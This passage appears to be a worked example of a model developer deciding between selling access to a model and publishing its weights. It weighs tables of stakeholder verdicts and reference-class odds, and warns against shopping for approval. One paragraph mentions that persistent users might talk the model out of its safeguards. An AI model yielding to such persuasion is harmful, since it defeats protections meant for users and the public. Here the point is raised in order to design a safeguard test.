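An outsider approves the list, which names all five groups, and the developer asks for verdicts:

| Group | In favour of selling access | In favour of publishing the weights |
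|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Academics | 14 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Safety organisations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Government agencies | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Citizens | 47 of 101 | 58 of 101 |

The citizens prefer publication because many of them dislike the idea of one company controlling the model.

If the groups' errors are independent of one another, the developer can multiply the effects. For selling access, the odds with all five groups are

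4 × 1.8 ÷ 3 ÷ 1.8 × 2 ÷ 1.2 = 2.2

The developer then tries other classes. It keeps the labs in every class because any lab could launch a comparable model itself. This leaves 16 possible combinations, and the table shows six of them.

| Reference class | Odds for selling access | Odds for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labs only | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Labs and academics | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Labs and governments | 14 | 0.3 |
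| Labs, academics and safety organisations | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Labs, governments and citizens | 12 | 0.3 |
| All five groups | 2.2 | 0.06 |

Publishing the weights fails under all 16 classes. Its best odds are about 1 to 1, when the developer counts only the labs and the citizens. It would still fail under all of them if the labs' objection only halved the odds. The developer should therefore keep the weights private, and it doesn't need to settle which class is right. It should reconsider only if the plan or the evidence changes.

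Ten of the 16 classes would permit selling access, so a developer that chose its class now could easily find one that did. Since it named all five groups in advance, it should hold back. The result is close enough for small changes to reverse it. The odds would be 3.3 to 1 if the academics' objection divided them by 2 instead of 3. They would be 3.9 to 1 if the safety organisations had only repeated the academics' findings, because their objection would then add nothing. The developer should leave its weights alone unless it has new evidence that one is wrong, in which case the outsider should decide whether to change it.

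If the developer had instead named only the labs and governments, and the outsider had accepted that, the odds would be 14 to 1 and the developer's own rule would permit the launch. Six of the 16 classes would still oppose it, and all six include the academics. A delay is easier to reverse than a harmful launch, so the developer should look into the academics' objection before going ahead.

In either case, the developer should find out what worries the academics. They may think persistent users could talk the model out of its safeguards. The two sides can then design a test together and agree beforehand which result would change the academics' verdict. If the model passes and the academics approve, the odds with all five groups rise to about 20 to 1, and selling access would pass under all 16 classes. If the model fails, the developer should repair the safeguards and ask for new verdicts.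 It should publish every result, because repeating a test until the model passes is another way of shopping for approval.

Some disagreements are too broad to settle with a test, such as one about the model's effect on jobs over ten years. In those cases, the developer could propose a smaller plan to the same five groups, such as selling access to a few hundred vetted customers for three months and then withdrawing the model unless the groups agree to continue.
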